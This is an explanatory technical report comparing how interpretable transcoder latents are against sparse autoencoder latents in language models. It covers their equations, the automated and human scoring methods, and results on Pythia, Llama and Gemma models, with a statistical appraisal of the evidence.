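# Interpretability of transcoder latents compared with sparse autoencoder latents

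## What the two kinds of dictionary learn and how their latents are judged

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are small neural networks that researchers train on the internal activity of a large language model. Both rewrite that activity as a sum of many simple units, only a few of which are active at any moment, in the hope that a person can understand what each unit responds to. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to reconstruct a vector from the model, while a transcoder is trained to predict the output vector of one model component from its input vector.

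Sparse autoencoders are more familiar than transcoders. People first argued for transcoders because of their use in tracing a model's computations, and only later claimed that their units are also easier to understand. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) make this second claim in the title of their paper, *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*. Evaluating it requires some knowledge of where in a model these networks sit and how people decide that a unit is understandable.

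### The activity that needs breaking up

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP sublayer (for "multilayer perceptron"), which works on each token separately. Neither sublayer overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result on. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write this as two steps, which in slightly simplified notation are

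$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \text{attention}(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

Since every step is an addition, the vector at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the sublayers before it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. (The Pythia models, an open family that several of the comparisons use, run the two sublayers side by side, so their MLPs read $x_{\text{pre}}$ instead of $x_{\text{mid}}$.)

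Inside the MLP, a linear map takes the incoming vector to a hidden layer, a simple nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit, and a second linear map returns the result to the size of the residual stream. The simplest such function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The hidden units are called neurons, and they are often hard to interpret individually. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic because it responds to several unrelated kinds of text, so an observer learns little about the input from knowing that it is active.

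Their suggested explanation is superposition. If a model has more things to represent than it has neurons, and if any one text involves only a few of those things, the model can give each thing its own direction across many neurons and put up with a little interference. The remedy follows from the diagnosis. Look for a larger set of directions, a dictionary, such that a few entries suffice to rebuild each activation vector:

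$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly it fires on this token, and $b$ is a constant. In a hypothetical example from Dunefsky and colleagues, a dictionary might split the activity on the last word of "Sally threw the ball to me" into one latent for personal pronouns, one for indirect objects and one for playing sports.

When there are more directions than dimensions, infinitely many combinations of them can reconstruct the same vector, so the problem is solvable only if nearly all the $f_i$ are required to be zero. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on the activations of the 512 MLP neurons in a one-layer model. Those neurons are in the middle of the MLP, whereas the SAEs relevant to a comparison with transcoders are trained on its input or output.

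### Equations for the SAE, the transcoder and the skip transcoder

An SAE has one hidden layer, much wider than its input. In the version that Dunefsky and colleagues trained,

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{SAE}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one latent. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder vector of latent $i$, and its match with $x$ sets how strongly the latent fires. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder vector, which the network scales by that strength and adds to the output. Training minimises

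$$\lVert x - \text{SAE}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1.$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' activations, and it pushes most of them to zero. Ideally the penalty would be the number of active latents (the "L0"), but a count does not change smoothly and so provides no useful gradient for training, which is why the sum is used instead. A larger $\lambda$ makes the activations sparser but the reconstruction worse.

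The transcoder keeps both equations of the network and changes the loss in one place:

$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1,$$

where $x$ is now the MLP's input and $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output. Nothing requires the transcoder to preserve $x$. If some part of the input makes no difference to what the MLP computes, a transcoder can ignore it free of charge, while an SAE trained on the same input has to spend latents on it or accept the error. That is the most natural reason for expecting the two to learn different latents, though it does not by itself say whose latents will be easier to read.

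In their 2025 comparison, Paulo and colleagues dropped the L1 penalty for both SAEs and transcoders and replaced ReLU with TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the others to zero. TopK fixes sparsity in advance, at 32, 64 or 128 active latents in their experiments, so the loss is squared error alone, with no $\lambda$ to tune.

They also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a direct linear path from input to output:

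$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2.$$

Skip transcoders add $W_{\text{skip}}$ because sparsity limits what an ordinary transcoder can compute. For a fixed set of $k$ active latents, an ordinary transcoder's output can vary along at most $k$ directions. The output of an MLP with many active neurons can vary along many more, so reproducing even a linear relation between the MLP's input and output could take a great many latents. $W_{\text{skip}}$ computes this linear part instead. Paulo and colleagues initialized $W_2$ and $W_{\text{skip}}$ to zero and $b_2$ to the average MLP output, so the transcoder starts training by predicting that average for every input. They left the question of what $W_{\text{skip}}$ learns to later work, so some of the MLP's function remains in a matrix that nobody has broken into latents.

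The inputs and targets line up as follows.

| Dictionary | Vector it reads | Vector it must produce |
|---|---|---|
| MLP-input SAE | MLP input | MLP input |
| MLP-output SAE | MLP output | MLP output |
| Transcoder | MLP input | MLP output |
| Skip transcoder | MLP input | MLP output, partly through a linear path |

A transcoder has the same input as an MLP-input SAE and is designed to differ from it only in its target. It has the same target as an MLP-output SAE, but it reads the MLP's input rather than its output. Dunefsky and colleagues used an MLP-input SAE when they read latents by hand and MLP-output SAEs when they measured accuracy. The advice of Paulo and colleagues concerns SAEs on MLP outputs. A difference between transcoders and SAEs in one of these comparisons may not appear in the other.

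### Why researchers built transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues credit the idea to two earlier, undeveloped proposals. One was the "MLP stretcher", an option in a code repository that Li, Marks and Mueller published in 2023. The other was "Predicting Future Activations", a note in the January 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, where Anthropic's interpretability team shares preliminary results.

The note lists three variants. The first predicts the MLP's neurons after the nonlinearity from their values before it. The second, which is what this report calls a transcoder, predicts the MLP's final output from the residual stream before it. The third does the same for an attention layer. The first two gave interpretable latents, but the team could not "yet confidently say whether these features are better or worse" than those of its ordinary SAEs. The team did claim that circuit analysis became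 much easier.

Circuit analysis is the search for the small part of a model that produces a given behaviour, and MLPs make this search difficult. Dunefsky and colleagues imagine a researcher with one SAE before an MLP and another after it, who finds that a latent for Polish surnames in the first helps to activate a latent in the second. The effect runs through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the researcher can establish it for only one sentence at a time. The researcher cannot tell from single sentences whether English surnames would also activate the later latent, or whether there are texts where the Polish latent fires and the later one does not. Averaging over many sentences hides what happens on any one of them.

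With transcoders the answer splits into two factors. A latent $j$ in a later layer's transcoder fires according to the dot product of its encoder vector $e_j$ with the residual stream. The residual stream is a sum, and one of its terms is the earlier MLP's output. Put the earlier transcoder in place of that MLP, and the term becomes a sum of decoder vectors $d_i$, each scaled by its latent's activation $z_i$. The direct contribution of earlier latent $i$ to later latent $j$ is then

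$$z_i \times (d_i \cdot e_j).$$

The first factor varies with the text, while the second, the dot product, depends only on trained weights. If the dot product is 0.5, the earlier latent adds half its strength to the later one's input, so it adds 2 when it fires at strength 4. The formula is only as accurate as the transcoder's approximation of the MLP, and it covers only the direct path on one token. Paths through attention heads need a further term, for which Dunefsky and colleagues treat the attention pattern as fixed.

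For this argument, transcoder latents need to be about as interpretable as SAE latents, since a circuit made of uninterpretable parts explains little, but they don't need to be more interpretable. Dunefsky and colleagues set themselves the same standard and wanted to show that switching to transcoders doesn't reduce interpretability. Circuit analysis remains the main use of transcoders. For example, Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used them to look for planning in Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The claim that transcoder latents are more interpretable than SAE latents came later and needs separate evidence.

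### Two measures of accuracy

Readable latents are of little use if together they rebuild the target badly, so comparisons normally report accuracy next to interpretability. One measure is variance explained,

$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert y - \hat{y}\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert y - \bar{y}\rVert^2},$$

where $y$ is the target vector on each token, $\hat{y}$ the dictionary's output and $\bar{y}$ the average target. A dictionary that always outputs the average gets 0, and a perfect one gets 1. The figure is relative to the target, which is something to keep in mind with the table above: 80% for an MLP-input SAE and 80% for a transcoder are shares of two different quantities.

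The other measure, loss increase, is how much worse the language model predicts the next token when the dictionary's output replaces the original vector. Dunefsky and colleagues recorded the intact model's average loss over 3.2 million tokens of web text, then ran the model again with the replacement and took the difference. For comparison, they also replaced the MLP's output with its average over the data, which shows how much a useless dictionary would raise the loss. Paulo and colleagues report the increase as a percentage, so a rise in loss from 3.00 to 3.03 is an increase of 1%.

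This test is easier for an MLP-output SAE than for a transcoder. The real MLP still runs, and the SAE only has to reconstruct its output from a compressed representation. A transcoder replaces the MLP and has to do its computation. Equal increases in loss therefore somewhat understate the transcoder's performance.

### How people and models judge a latent

The oldest way to judge a latent is to run the model over a large body of text, collect the passages where the latent fires most strongly, and read them for a pattern. Hanna and Ameisen also display the words that the latent's decoder vector makes more or less likely as the next token. Dunefsky and colleagues call reading top examples an imperfect proxy. It is also slow, and the dictionaries of Paulo and colleagues have between 32,768 and 131,072 latents each, so researchers will read only a sample.

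Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used a language model for this job. GPT-4 read text in which a neuron of the older model GPT-2 was active, wrote a short explanation, and then predicted the neuron's activity from that explanation. The score measures how well the prediction fits the actual activity. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, turned this method into a cheaper open-source pipeline for SAE latents. The 2025 comparison with transcoders uses that pipeline in the following form.

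1. Run the model over 10 million tokens and record where each latent fires and how strongly.
2. Sort each latent's activating passages by strength into ten quantiles, from weakest to strongest, and draw four passages of 32 tokens from each.
3. Show these 40 passages, with the active tokens highlighted, to an explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B, which writes a short description of what they have in common.
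4. Give the description to a scorer model, again Llama 3.1 70B, together with 100 passages. The latent fires in 50 of these, five from each quantile, and stays silent in the other 50.

Examples are sampled across quantiles because a latent's strongest examples can mislead. The 2024 paper describes a latent whose top passages are all about buffers, things that separate or protect. The explainer's first description was based only on those passages and covered only that meaning. When shown passages from the whole range, the explainer identified that the latent also fires on "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The second description scored much better, with 93% on detection, the simplest of the tests, compared with 74% for the first.

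In detection scoring, the scorer model reads the description and a few unmarked passages, five at a time in the 2024 set-up. It returns a 1 for each passage where it predicts the latent fires and a 0 for each of the others. The detection score is the share of correct answers.

As an invented example, a latent fires on "charged" where a text reports a criminal accusation, more weakly on "accused" and "summoned", and never on "charged" in passages about batteries or hotel bills. The explainer's description is "verbs reporting that someone faces criminal charges". The scorer correctly accepts 43 of the 50 activating passages: all 25 from the five strongest quantiles, 13 of 15 from the next three, and 5 of 10 from the weakest two, where the wording is vaguer. It correctly rejects 46 of the 50 non-activating passages and wrongly accepts 4 that mention a trial. The score is (43 + 46) / 100, or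 89%.

A description can be too broad or too narrow, which EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, discusses as failures of precision and of recall. If the explainer had written "anything about crime or courts", the scorer might accept 48 of the 50 activating passages but also 14 of the 50 silent ones, for a score of (48 + 36) / 100, or 84%. "The word 'charged' in reports of fraud" would be too narrow. If the scorer accepted 20 activating passages and no silent ones, the score would be (20 + 50) / 100, or 70%.

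A scorer that answers 1 every time is right on exactly half the passages, and one that guesses at random is right on half of them on average. Chance accuracy is therefore 50%, and a latent at 75% is halfway between chance and a perfect score. Paulo and colleagues checked this in 2024 by pairing latents with randomly chosen descriptions and found a median of 51%. Latents from an untrained SAE with random weights reached 54%.

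Fuzzing tests a description on individual tokens. The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. For the invented latent, a mark on "charged" in "police charged him with theft" is right, and a mark on "battery" in a passage about telephones is wrong. A description that names the right kind of word but the wrong kind of context tends to do well on fuzzing and poorly on detection. In Paulo and colleagues' main comparison of SAEs and transcoders, the interpretability score is the average of the fuzzing and detection scores over about 500 latents for each dictionary.

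Simulation, the original test from Bills and colleagues, is the most demanding of the three. A model predicts from the description alone how strongly the latent fires on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true strengths. For example, if the true strengths on the seven words of "Police charged him with theft on Monday" are 0, 9, 0, 2, 3, 0, 0 and the model predicts 0, 8, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, the correlation is about 0.90. Guessing scores near 0 on this test, so a simulation score of 0.45 is not comparable to a detection score of 45%. Simulation also costs at least five times as much as the other two tests by the 2024 estimate, and the 2025 comparison applied it to only 50 latents per dictionary.

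### Firing depends on the encoder alone

For transcoders, it is important that reading top examples, detection, fuzzing and simulation all concern when a latent fires. In the equations above, that depends only on $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ (under TopK, it also depends on the other latents' pre-activations, which again involve only the encoder). Scrambling every decoder vector in a finished dictionary would therefore ruin its output without changing any of these interpretability scores.

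But a transcoder differs most plainly from an MLP-input SAE in its decoder, which predicts the MLP's output, while the SAE's decoder reconstructs the input. The training target affects the scores only indirectly, by influencing which encoder vectors are learned. A higher score for transcoders would therefore mean that training to predict the MLP's output produces encoders whose firing patterns are easier to interpret. It would not directly measure whether the latents' effects on the rest of the model are easier to understand.

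Bricken and colleagues wanted a dictionary whose latents have firing conditions and downstream effects that a person can describe, with the two descriptions fitting together. OpenAI's announcement of its neuron-scoring work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, lists the failure to explain downstream effects among the method's limitations. It gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which might help predict a capital letter or count sentences. An explanation of the neuron's inputs fits both. The 2024 pipeline paper reports a real case from an SAE on Gemma 2 9B, a latent that makes the model produce words to do with reputation. The latent's detection score is only 60% because the contexts in which it fires have no simple description, although its effect on the output does. The paper proposes a separate score for effects, but the comparison of SAEs with transcoders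 did not use it.

When Dunefsky and colleagues interpreted latents by hand, they compared the transcoder with an SAE whose encoder takes the MLP's input, because the transcoder's encoder takes the same input.

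## A blind human comparison on Pythia-410M

Dunefsky and colleagues compared 50 random latents from a transcoder with 50 from an MLP-input SAE, both at layer 15 of 24 in Pythia-410M. Both dictionaries take the MLP input, so neither received information that the other lacked. They also had a similar loss and a similar average number of active latents per token, which matters because a dictionary might be easier to interpret just because it is sparser.

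Before the rating began, the team used part of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, to find the passages that activated each latent most strongly. They then shuffled the 100 latents together. A single rater read each latent's passages without knowing which dictionary the latent came from and recorded whether the passages seemed to share a pattern. The team looked up the latents' origins only after the last one had been rated.

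The blinding was worthwhile because the raters were also the team proposing transcoders, and people who expect to find a pattern in a list of passages often find one. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had already warned in *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models* (2024), a forum post from seven weeks before the paper, that reading top examples invites confirmation bias.

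The counts were as follows.

| Dictionary | Interpretable | Maybe | Uninterpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 41 | 8 | 1 |
| MLP-input SAE | 38 | 8 | 4 |

Dunefsky and colleagues concluded that transcoder latents are "approximately as interpretable" as SAE latents, and that transcoders therefore carry no penalty.

### How much 50 latents per dictionary can show

The transcoder's share of interpretable latents is 82% and the SAE's is 76%, a gap of 6 percentage points. The standard error of that gap, which is roughly how far it would move from one random draw of latents to another, is

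$$\sqrt{\frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{50} + \frac{0.76 \times 0.24}{50}} \approx 0.08,$$

or 8 points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 points in the SAE's favour to about 22 points in the transcoder's. So the result is compatible with equal interpretability, with a moderate transcoder advantage, and with a small transcoder disadvantage.

The claim of no penalty depends on the lower end of this interval. The test makes a large penalty unlikely, which is encouraging for circuit analysis, but it can't exclude a penalty of 5 points. It is also only weak evidence against the later claim by Paulo and colleagues, based on automated scores, that transcoder latents are more interpretable. If the SAE's true rate were 76%, the transcoder's would have to be about 95% for this test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a true gap of 6 points with the same reliability would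 take around 700 latents per dictionary.

The more striking contrast, 1 uninterpretable latent against 4, rests on only five latents. If both dictionaries had the same true rate of uninterpretable latents, chance would split five of them at least this unevenly more than a third of the time.

The standard error also accounts only for the choice of latents from two trained dictionaries. The test used one transcoder, one SAE, one layer and one rater. A second training run or a stricter rater could have changed either percentage, and the counts cannot be used to estimate by how much. The test was also fairly lenient, since the rater only had to find a pattern in the strongest examples. As the latent for "buffer" and "Buffy" showed, a description that fits those examples can miss much of what a latent responds to. Because 38 of the 50 SAE latents passed, the test had limited room to show that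 another dictionary was better.

### Latents that fire on one token

In the caption of the table of counts, Dunefsky and colleagues also labelled 6 of the interpretable transcoder latents and 16 of the interpretable SAE latents "context-free". These latents appeared to fire on a single token, with no evident pattern in the surrounding text.

In the team's transcoder on the smaller model GPT2-small, latent 355 in layer 8 fires on semicolons inside parenthetical citations, such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", so it is not context-free. A latent that fired on semicolons in general would be. Both would be interpretable in the sense that a person could say when they fire. But the context-free latent would show only that the token is a semicolon, which is already clear from the text, whereas latent 355 shows that the model has combined the semicolon with the names, years and brackets around it.

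The difference between 6 and 16 is larger than chance would usually produce. As shares of all 50 latents, they are 12% and 32%, a gap of 20 percentage points with a standard error of 8. If the true shares were equal, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time (Fisher's exact test). As shares of the interpretable latents alone, they are 15% and 42%, and the probability is about 1%.

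Subtracting the context-free latents from the interpretable ones leaves the transcoder with 35 latents (70%) and the SAE with 22 (44%). The gap is 26 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 45. The transcoder looks better when counting only interpretable latents that depend on context, although the overall rates of interpretability are close.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this contrast. The label was an additional judgment on top of the three-way rating, and its boundary is unclear because a rater who sees only top examples may miss a contextual pattern or imagine one. The table also allows several contrasts, and choosing the largest makes a small p-value more likely. With three contrasts, a cautious analyst would lower the usual 5% threshold to about 1.7%, which the comparison over all 50 latents misses and the comparison over interpretable latents just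 meets. However, the team had sorted latents in much the same way in the April forum post, so they are unlikely to have invented the category because of this contrast.

If the difference is real, the training targets could plausibly explain it. The residual stream starts with the token's embedding, so information about the token's identity can persist into the MLP's input at layer 15. An SAE trained on that input has to reconstruct this information along with everything else, and a latent devoted to one common token is an efficient way to do so. A transcoder can ignore the token's identity except where the MLP's output depends on it, so it would be expected to have fewer single-token latents, as the rater found. However, the experiment didn't test this explanation, and an SAE trained with different settings might have had a different share of single-token latents.

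The pattern probably also depends on depth. In GPT2-small, Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoder latents in the first layer tend to be single-token ones, which is unsurprising because only one attention sublayer comes before the first MLP to bring in context. Any advantage the transcoder has at layer 15 may not exist near the start of a model.

### Other human readings of transcoder latents

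In an earlier, less careful survey described in the April post, Dunefsky and colleagues read the top examples of the first 30 live latents (those that fire often enough to study) in a transcoder on layer 8 of GPT2-small. They found a pattern in all but one. Five latents fired on a single token regardless of context, four each fired on different forms of one verb, such as "fight", "fights" and "fought", and the remaining 20 had more complex patterns. The single-token share, 5 of 30 or 17%, is close to the 12% for the Pythia transcoder. But the survey was not blind and included no SAE, so it doesn't show whether an SAE on the same layer would have had more single-token latents.

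The team also tried to interpret latents without reading any text, using only the transcoders' weights and the activations on particular passages. In one case study, they started from a position where latent 355 fired strongly and traced which earlier latents had contributed. They inferred what a first-layer latent responds to by finding the tokens in the vocabulary whose embeddings had the highest dot products with its encoder vector. A token's embedding is the vector the model assigns to it before any layer has run.

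The strongest contributions to latent 355 at the position itself came from first-layer latents for semicolons. Attention also carried contributions from three latents at earlier positions: one for years such as 1973 and 1966, one for an opening bracket, and one in layer 6 that itself drew on latents for Eastern European and English surnames. The team guessed that latent 355 fires on semicolons in citations before looking at its top examples, which were semicolons in citations.

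This is stronger evidence about a latent than a reading of its top examples, because the hypothesis and the check used different kinds of information. It also partly explains why the latent fires. In six of the case studies, the team even barred information about which first-layer latents were active on a given passage, since single-token latents can reveal the words. None of this compares transcoders with SAEs, though. The method relies on the transcoder's direct link between an encoder before the MLP and a decoder after it, so the team did no matching exercise for SAE latents.

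*Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) later applied transcoders to a model trained on data from individual cells, with gene names in place of ordinary text. The researchers drew 20 random latents from layer 12, all active on at least one token in 10,000, and judged 7 (35%) interpretable.

This looks far worse than 82%, but the standard was stricter. A latent passed only if it consistently fired on the tokens of a specific gene or gene family. One latent that fired on the token "OL" in the gene names GOLGA4, GOLGA8A and GOLPH3 failed, as did another that fired on a "2" at the end of gene names. The Pythia test counted any visible pattern, so a rater there might well have passed both, perhaps as context-free. Human percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare even when the dictionaries are of the same kind. The Pythia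 test avoids this problem because the same person rated an SAE alongside the transcoder. The single-cell study had no SAE for comparison.

### Sparsity and loss against a different SAE

Alongside the blind test, Dunefsky and colleagues compared how accurately transcoders and SAEs stand in for the original activations at a given level of sparsity. They used GPT2-small (about 120 million parameters), Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, and this time trained the SAEs on MLP outputs. For each model, they trained several dictionaries of both kinds, varying $\lambda$, the weight on the sparsity penalty. They plotted each dictionary's average number of active latents against the language model's loss with the dictionary in place. A method is better if it gives a lower loss at the same number of active latents.

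Transcoders did as well as SAEs or better on all three models, and the gap seemed to widen with model size. In the April post, which reports a similar result for layer 8 of GPT2-small, Dunefsky and colleagues say they had expected transcoders to do worse, because a transcoder has to account for the MLP's computation as well as represent its result.

The training settings weaken the comparison. Dunefsky and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty but had little computing power to try other settings, and they accept that SAEs might have outperformed the transcoders with different ones. In the April post, the SAEs and transcoders all used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. A rate that suits one loss function may suit another less well, so some of the SAEs' extra error could come from poorly matched settings.

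The loss test, however, is easier for an MLP-output SAE than for a transcoder. The sizes of both effects are unknown, so we can't assume they cancel. The widening gap on larger models is especially hard to interpret, because settings that suit SAEs on a small model may suit them less well on a larger one. The results still support the more modest conclusion that transcoders can roughly match the accuracy of SAEs at similar sparsity when one layer is replaced at a time.

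Small errors at single layers add up to a substantial one when transcoders replace MLPs across a whole model. According to the April post, replacing all twelve MLPs of GPT2-small with transcoders raised its loss from 3.59 to 4.23. With the first and last MLPs left intact, the loss was 4.06. The post gives no SAE figure for comparison.

Dunefsky and colleagues also treat the number of active latents as a proxy for interpretability, reasoning that a sparser description is easier to read. The blind test suggests that this proxy is rough, since the two dictionaries were similarly sparse, yet nearly three times as many latents in the SAE as in the transcoder responded to a single token regardless of context. The sparsity curves also involve MLP-output SAEs, whose latents the rater never saw. The abstract's claim that transcoders are at least on par with SAEs therefore combines results for two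 kinds of SAE, one judged on readability and the other on accuracy.

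## Automated scores on Pythia, Llama and Gemma models

Paulo and colleagues measured both readability and accuracy on the same dictionaries. They scored about 500 latents from each, compared with 50 in the blind human test. Their SAEs are MLP-output SAEs, which the human rater did not see.

### Training and scoring

Paulo and colleagues trained SAEs, plain transcoders (those without a skip connection) and skip transcoders on Pythia-160M. On Pythia-410M, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, they compared only SAEs and skip transcoders. Every dictionary uses TopK and was trained on 8 billion tokens, from the Pile (Pythia's own training corpus) for the Pythia models and from RedPajama v2, a web corpus, for the other two. They did not add the auxiliary loss term that some recipes use to revive dead latents.

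In each comparison, the SAE and the transcoder have the same number of latents and the same $k$. A mismatch in either could make the results misleading, because a dictionary's width and sparsity may affect how easy its latents are to describe.

The scoring follows the steps described earlier. The team measured variance explained and loss increase on 500,000 tokens of OpenWebText using SAEBench, a public collection of tests for SAEs.

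### Scores on four models

In each cell below, the first figure is for the SAE and the second for the skip transcoder.

| Model | Latents | k | Detection (%) | Fuzzing (%) | Simulation | Loss increase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 32 | 70.2 → 80.9 | 74.6 → 86.4 | 0.28 → 0.47 | 1.10 → 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 64 | 67.2 → 81.1 | 71.8 → 86.9 | 0.30 → 0.42 | 0.79 → 0.59 |
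| Pythia-410M | 65,536 | 32 | 72.7 → 83.8 | 78.4 → 89.5 | 0.35 → 0.51 | 0.49 → 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 32 | 71.7 → 79.4 | 77.2 → 85.7 | 0.34 → 0.44 | 1.50 → 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 32 | 75.8 → 79.6 | 80.5 → 84.6 | 0.35 → 0.44 | 1.60 → 0.53 |

The skip transcoder does better on every measure in every row. On fuzzing, it leads by 11.8 and 15.1 percentage points in the two Pythia-160M rows, 11.1 on Pythia-410M, 8.5 on Llama and 4.1 on Gemma. Its leads on detection are similar, ranging from 3.8 to 13.9 points.

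Guessing gets 50%, so these gaps are larger than they look. On Pythia-160M with $k = 64$, the average SAE latent is 44% of the way from chance to a perfect fuzzing score, and the average skip-transcoder latent is 74% of the way. On Gemma, the figures are 61% and 69%, respectively.

The table has no error bars, but a rough calculation shows that the sampling of latents can't account for the pattern. If the scores of individual latents had a standard deviation of 20 points, which would be a wide spread, the difference between two averages over 500 latents would have a standard error of about 1.3 points. Even Gemma's gaps would then be around three standard errors. The simulation results are less certain because they cover only 50 latents per dictionary. If simulation scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error would be 0.04, and the gaps on Llama and Gemma would be a little over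 two standard errors. As with the human test, this calculation accounts for the sampling of latents but not for differences between training runs.

Paulo and colleagues also found that scores vary more among SAE latents than among transcoder latents, so a researcher who picks an SAE latent at random is less sure of getting one that is easy to describe.

The transcoder's shrinking advantage over the SAE is not clearly an effect of model size, because the number of latents, the training text and the model family change along with size. The largest model also has only about 2 billion parameters. The gap is smaller on Gemma mostly because its SAE scores higher. Gemma's SAE has the best fuzzing score of the five SAEs, and its skip transcoder has the lowest score of the five skip transcoders by a small margin.

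The comparisons above assume that the scores measure how well the descriptions fit the latents, which may not hold. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports that, on a set of 50 latents, simple rules that ignore the description beat a Llama 3.1 70B scorer at fuzzing.

### Descriptions tested on weak activations

Paulo and colleagues drew the test passages from ten quantiles of activation strength, so they could check how accurate the descriptions were at each level. Accuracy falls as activations get weaker, but more slowly for plain and skip transcoders than for SAEs.

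They take this as a sign that transcoder latents are more monosemantic. If a latent has a single meaning, its description should stay accurate even when the latent fires weakly. Suppose a latent fires strongly on "charged" in crime reports and weakly on "charged" in passages about batteries. A description about criminal charges would fit the strong activations but not the weak ones. If the weak activations came from vaguer accusations instead, the description would fit both.

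A vague description could produce the same result. "Anything about crime or courts" would fit many weak activations, but it would also lead the scorer to accept more passages where the latent is silent. Paulo and colleagues found a lower rate of such false positives for transcoders, so vaguer descriptions are unlikely to be the cause. (They call this greater sensitivity, though the usual statistical term for few false positives is specificity.)

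Transcoder latents can also have this problem. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025), a follow-up by a group that includes two of the same researchers, shows a skip-transcoder latent from the small language model SmolLM2-135M. In the top 70% of its activation range, the latent fires on several kinds of token within the documentation text of Python code. At lower activations, it fires in many different contexts. The quantile result describes averages, so a researcher who finds a clear pattern in the passages that activate a transcoder latent most strongly still has to check the passages that activate it weakly.

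The choice of passages may also help explain why the human test found so little difference between transcoders and SAEs. On Pythia-410M, the rater judged 82% of transcoder latents and 76% of SAE latents interpretable, while the automated scores differ by 11.1 points. The rater saw only the passages that activated each latent most strongly, and the two dictionaries differ least on such passages in the automated test. The two gaps are not directly comparable, however, because one is in the share of latents and the other in the share of correct answers, and the tests used different kinds of SAE.

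Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, also found that scores depend on which activations are sampled. They compared transcoder latents with individual MLP neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B by testing how easily a judge could tell the passages that activate one unit from those that activate another. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder latents when the test used only the strongest activations, but clearly worse when it sampled across quantiles. A test restricted to top examples could likewise miss a real difference between SAEs and transcoders, though Shabalin and Piotrowski did not include SAEs.

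### What the skip connection contributes

The table above compares SAEs with skip transcoders, which take a different input vector and add a linear skip connection. Only the plain transcoders on Pythia-160M let us separate the effects of these two differences.

Transcoders without the skip connection score nearly as well as skip transcoders. With $k = 32$ they reach 85.4% on fuzzing, 78.7% on detection and 0.46 on simulation. They lead SAEs on fuzzing by 10.8 points, compared with 11.8 for skip transcoders. With $k = 64$ they reach 83.7% on fuzzing and 77.5% on detection, and their fuzzing lead is 11.9 points, compared with 15.1 for skip transcoders. (The table has no simulation score for $k = 64$.) The skip connection is therefore only a small part of what makes transcoder latents easier to describe.

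The skip transcoder is more accurate than the SAE, and the plain transcoder is less accurate. With $k = 32$, the plain transcoder raises the model's loss by 1.23%, the SAE by 1.10% and the skip transcoder by 0.73%. With $k = 64$, the increases are 1.46%, 0.79% and 0.59%. A researcher choosing between an SAE and a plain transcoder on this model would have to trade some accuracy for interpretability. Paulo and colleagues claim that skip transcoders "Pareto-dominate" SAEs, meaning that they do at least as well on both accuracy and interpretability. That claim depends on the skip connection. Quirke and colleagues later made a similar point, that transcoders sometimes reconstruct worse than SAEs and the skip connection fixes this.

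The plain transcoder gets worse when the number of active latents doubles to $k = 64$, going from 1.23% to 1.46%. This is odd because more active latents should make it easier to imitate the MLP, and the SAE and the skip transcoder both improve. Training minimises squared error instead of the model's loss, so the loss can rise even when the squared error falls. The plain transcoder with $k = 64$ may also have trained badly, in which case its loss figure understates what a plain transcoder can do.

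Other results are also mixed, and whether a plain transcoder does better or worse than an MLP-output SAE on loss seems to depend on the model and the training recipe. Dunefsky and colleagues found that plain transcoders matched or beat MLP-output SAEs in all three of their models. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) found the opposite on Gemma 2 2B in *Gemma Scope*, a large public release of SAEs from Google DeepMind. Plain transcoders raised the loss more than MLP-output SAEs at the same sparsity. They suggest several possible reasons, including that Gemma's MLPs have a more complicated, gated design than GPT2-small's, and that the newer activation rule they used may help SAEs more than transcoders.

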